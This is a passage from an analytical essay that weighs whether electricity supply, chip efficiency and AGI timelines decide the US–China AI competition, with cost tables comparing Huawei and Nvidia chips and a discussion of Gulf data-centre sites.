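American data centres could plausibly get much less power than they need. Nvidia's 2026 chips need 14 to 17 GW worldwide if they draw as much as the GB200 rack, or about 23 GW if they all draw as much as Rubin. The American share, three-quarters of the total, needs 11 to 17 GW. If the United States could supply only 5 GW for them, 50% to 70% of the American share would sit idle, but the rest would still equal 5 to 8 million H100s, or four to seven times what China is adding. The 5 GW figure is very pessimistic, since nearly 4 GW of private plants alone was running in October.

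Counting existing chips widens the margin further. If 25 million new H100-equivalents increase the world's stock 2.5-fold this year, the stock at the start of 2026 was about 17 million. Epoch AI estimates that this stock needs 30 GW, or 1.8 kW per H100-equivalent. That is close to what an H100 needs when the rest of its site is included, so the estimate is reasonable. An American share of 75% of that stock is 12.5 million, and a Chinese share of 15% is 2.5 million. If the United States had installed no new chips in 2026, it would still end the year with more than three times China's stock, and China would need another seven years at its present rate to catch up.

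An American company that is short of power can also keep its best chips running by switching off old ones first, or by replacing them. With a fixed supply of electricity, its computing power can still grow as fast as chips become more efficient. At about 40% a year, it would grow more than fivefold in five years. Replacing chips early is expensive, and only companies that can buy the newest chips can do so.

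### What cheap electricity is worth

Epoch AI modelled the yearly cost of a data centre with 1 GW of IT power that belongs to an American hyperscaler. The total is about $8.5 billion. The model assumes that the site pays 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, runs at 71% of its capacity on average, and uses 14% more power than its computing equipment alone. Electricity then costs:

> 1 GW × 1.14 × 0.71 × 8,760 hours = 7.1 TWh, or about $0.6 billion a year

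Electricity is 7% of the total yearly cost, but its share depends on how long the owner keeps the computers. If the owner keeps them only three years, the yearly cost rises to $13 billion and electricity's share falls below 5%. Over seven years, its share is about 8%.

Other estimates of electricity's share of costs are higher or lower. Mujtaba reports in *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* that the chairman of Foxconn, which assembles Nvidia's servers, put the electricity bill of a 1 GW Rubin data centre at $1.3 billion a year and said depreciation would cost six times as much. Electricity would then be 14% of the two costs combined. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimated that energy made up only 2% to 6% of the cost of developing a frontier model, because that cost also includes researchers' pay. The paper warns that power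 can be hard to obtain even when it is a small share of the cost.

Halving the price of electricity would save 1% to 3% of the cost of developing an AI model and 3.5% to 7% of the cost of running a data centre. In Epoch AI's model, the saving is about $0.3 billion a year for a site that costs around $44 billion to build.

The extra hardware cost of Huawei's chips is far larger than that. The table estimates the cost of running one H100-equivalent for a year on Huawei's 950DT in China and on Nvidia's B300 in the United States. It assumes that the 950DT costs $20,000 and needs 1.7 kW, and that the B300 costs $40,000 and needs 2.5 kW. Huawei's power figure is a guess based on the older CloudMatrix. The yearly hardware charge is 24% of the purchase price, following Epoch AI, and electricity costs 5.6 cents per kilowatt-hour in China and 8.34 cents in the United States.

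| Per H100-equivalent per year | Huawei 950DT | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | $9,600 | $3,800 |
| Electricity | $1,200 | $500 |
| Total | $10,800 | $4,300 |

If the Chinese government gave the electricity away, Huawei's chip would still cost more than twice as much to use.

The answer is very different for some inference. When a model generates a reply, the chip has to read the model's data from memory repeatedly, so memory bandwidth matters more than arithmetic. Huawei's 950DT and the B300 cost almost the same for that bandwidth, about $1,350 a year per terabyte per second, including electricity. Free electricity would give Huawei a cost advantage of about 12%. But by September Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan for the 950DT, and at that price it costs about 70% more than the B300 for the same bandwidth.

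### When would the surplus matter?

If China could buy American chips in large numbers, they would work just as well there, and China could plug them in sooner than the United States could. Three million H200s would need about 5 GW, or 4% of the firm capacity China added in 2025. If those chips came out of American supply, China would add 4.2 million H100-equivalents this year and the United States 15.8 million. The share of new American chips that would have to sit idle for the two countries to add equal amounts would fall from 94% to 73%. With newer chips or larger sales, it could fall to the 50% in the Institute for Progress projection, and then an American power shortage might well determine which country added more.

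Beijing and Nvidia are both now holding back such sales, but either could change course within weeks, while a power station takes years to build. So an American government that expects to be short of power has another reason to keep controlling exports.

In Epoch AI's optimistic case, Chinese memory output grows as planned and supplies enough high-bandwidth memory for Huawei to produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. At the CloudMatrix's efficiency, these would draw roughly 26 to 40 GW, up to a third of the firm capacity China added in 2025, so power would still not be the obstacle.

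Nvidia's chips need about 0.6 to 1.0 kW per H100-equivalent this year. If their efficiency improves by 40% a year for four years, they would need 0.16 to 0.26 kW in 2030. American AI would then need 2 to 5 GW of new power that year to add as much computing as Huawei. Developers had 58 GW of data centres under construction in November 2026, and even the pessimists expect the grid to gain more than 20 GW of firm capacity a year by the end of the decade. For China to match American additions, the optimistic memory forecast would have to be right and American construction would have to nearly stop.

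If the race lasts into the late 2030s, China could have time to make as many chips as it wants, and power would then limit both countries. Each country's usable computing would be the power it has available for AI multiplied by the computing it gets from each watt. If Chinese chips stayed four years behind and efficiency kept improving by 40% a year, China would need about 3.8 times as much power as the United States for the same computing. China could supply that, since it now adds roughly seven times as much firm capacity a year as the United States.

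Huawei's plan to stack logic dies fits such a future well. Epoch AI expects the stacked chips to use more power than single-layer chips of the same density, but a country with cheap electricity can accept that to make up for the lithography machines it can't buy.

A long race favours China on present trends, but the United States would also have ten years or more to build, and its pace of construction is the trend most likely to change. It added about 44 GW of gas plants a year in the early 2000s, and the waits for gas turbines and the first new reactors should be much less of a problem by the mid-2030s.

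Xie's forecast that electricity will decide the contest depends on electricity being the main cost of AI services. On the estimates above, it is only 5% to 14% of the cost of running a data centre. If the contest is over cheap inference and wide use, competition would push prices towards the total cost, most of which is hardware.

A better version of his argument applies if companies build too many data centres. An owner who has already paid for the chips will keep them running as long as customers pay more than the running cost, much of which is electricity. The country with cheaper power could then keep old chips in use longer and undercut everyone else.

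Even then, the chips would have to be efficient. *AI's Bottleneck Is Power*, a newsletter post based on a translated article by Weijin Research, compared subsidised Chinese power at 5.6 cents with American industrial power at 9.1 cents. The CloudMatrix uses 2.3 times as much electricity per operation as the Nvidia rack, so its electricity costs about 40% more per operation despite the lower price. China would need power at about 4 cents to match the Nvidia rack's electricity cost. To match Rubin, if Nvidia's claim of a 5.4-fold improvement holds, it would need power at about 0.7 cents, well below the two cents that Xie gives for desert solar.

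### How the date of AGI changes the answer

If AGI arrives within two or three years, China's electricity surplus will matter very little. The chips that will train those models already exist or are on order, and almost all of them are designed by Nvidia, Google or other American companies. American electricity supply would matter a great deal, because private power plants are slow to build and S&P Global expects the generation shortage to be worst in 2028 and 2029. But a shortage then would delay American companies without giving China the means to overtake them.

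Astral Codex Ten estimates that a tenfold lead in computing is roughly equal to a lead of one to two years. This agrees with EPRI's figures, which show training compute growing 4.2-fold a year, or tenfold in 1.6 years. At that rate, a power shortage that idled half of all American AI chips would cause a delay of about six months. The delay could matter enormously if AI systems were speeding up AI research by then, but very little otherwise. A developer could also protect its training runs by cutting inference.

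If AGI arrives around 2030, the answer depends on the memory forecast and on American construction, and present evidence suggests China would need luck on both. If AGI arrives in the late 2030s, China's electricity surplus could be decisive. The Astral Codex Ten post is otherwise confident about the American lead, but it expects China to solve its chip shortage "likely sometime in the 2030s". People who draw opposite conclusions from the same electricity figures may therefore be disagreeing about when AGI will arrive.

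According to the same post, China plans to accept a lag of one or two years in models while it spends about a decade catching up in chips, and to use its weaker AI more widely in factories, drones and robots. That plan makes sense if AI keeps improving gradually, but it would fail if whoever reached some threshold first gained a permanent lead.

### Putting American chips abroad

American companies can also deal with a power shortage by sending their chips to a country that has enough electricity. In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi. G42, an Emirati technology company, would build the campus and run it with several American companies. It would include Stargate UAE, a 1 GW data centre for OpenAI.

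Epoch AI guessed in 2025 that Stargate UAE would reach its full gigawatt around 2029 and that the whole campus would reach 5 GW around 2030. It very roughly estimated the full campus's computing capacity at 20 million H100-equivalents, more than Huawei could produce in a year under the optimistic forecast for 2030. The campus's 5 GW would be within EPRI's range for the largest training run of 2030.

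The same list included plans for 3 GW in South Korea, 1.5 GW in Saudi Arabia and 1 GW each in France and India. With Abu Dhabi, they add up to about 11.5 GW. That is not much compared with the 50 to 100 GW that American AI might need at home by 2030, and developers often finish such projects late or not at all. The sites would also compete with American ones for turbines and transformers.

Placing chips abroad carries risks that a site in Texas does not. The host government controls the land, power supply and permits, and could use them as leverage in a dispute. Foreign staff and suppliers would have more chances to divert chips or steal model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Abu Dhabi also lies across the Gulf from Iran, and a data centre that covers several square miles is impossible to hide or move. A developer could reduce its losses by using foreign sites for inference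 and keeping its most valuable training at home, but then foreign electricity would not help to power that training, which is the hardest part of the problem.

Washington would also have to keep Chinese customers out. Enforcing the November rule on remote access in the Gulf would depend partly on the host government's cooperation, and the United Arab Emirates trades heavily with China too.

These are reasons for caution, but the option is real. China has no good equivalent because it is short of chips rather than sites with the power to run them.

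### Is there a race to win?

All these calculations assume that a country gains something by having more computing power at a given moment. Graylin, who has spent 35 years building technology businesses in China, disputes this in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an essay for the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis. He argues that AI development is continuous and has no finish line, that rivals can copy each advance, and that no lead lasts. He points out that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted four years.

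In Graylin's account, one side wins a simple race or an arms race by being first or by denying technology to the other. Several sides can win an innovation race or a platform race, where success depends on how widely people use the technology. He thinks the United States is putting its money into the first two kinds of competition while China competes in the other two.

He says the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while the American government was tightening its export controls. If that is right, America's large lead in computing gives it only a small lead in models. This weakens the case that chips decide the race, but it doesn't support the case that electricity does, because electricity helps train models only by running chips.

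He also notes that four of the six most-used models in April 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese. OpenRouter's customers are likely to be unusually sensitive to price, and many large companies buy directly from American developers. He says Chinese models cost about a tenth as much as American ones. Cheap power can't explain that discount, because even free electricity would cut the cost of running a data centre by 14% at most. Model size is a likelier reason, as Graylin says the leading open models are usually much smaller than closed ones.

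Competing on how widely AI is used would still take computing power. Even Sugon 8000 could meet at most a tenth of China's demand for inference, so the chip shortage limits how widely Chinese companies can use AI as well as how well they can train it. Small models that run on phones or laptops avoid the shortage, but they don't need gigawatts of electricity either. China's electricity would help more with the rest of the economy that AI is supposed to improve. According to Graylin, China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots, and the factories that use them run on the same grid.

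Graylin's strongest point is that if the two countries are competing over many years to use AI well, an advantage in this year's chips or power stations matters much less than either side's advocates suggest. His argument is weakest if AI becomes able to rapidly improve itself, since a lead of a few months might then be impossible to close. He doubts that this will happen but can't rule it out, and governments that take the possibility seriously will keep tracking chip supplies and power capacity.
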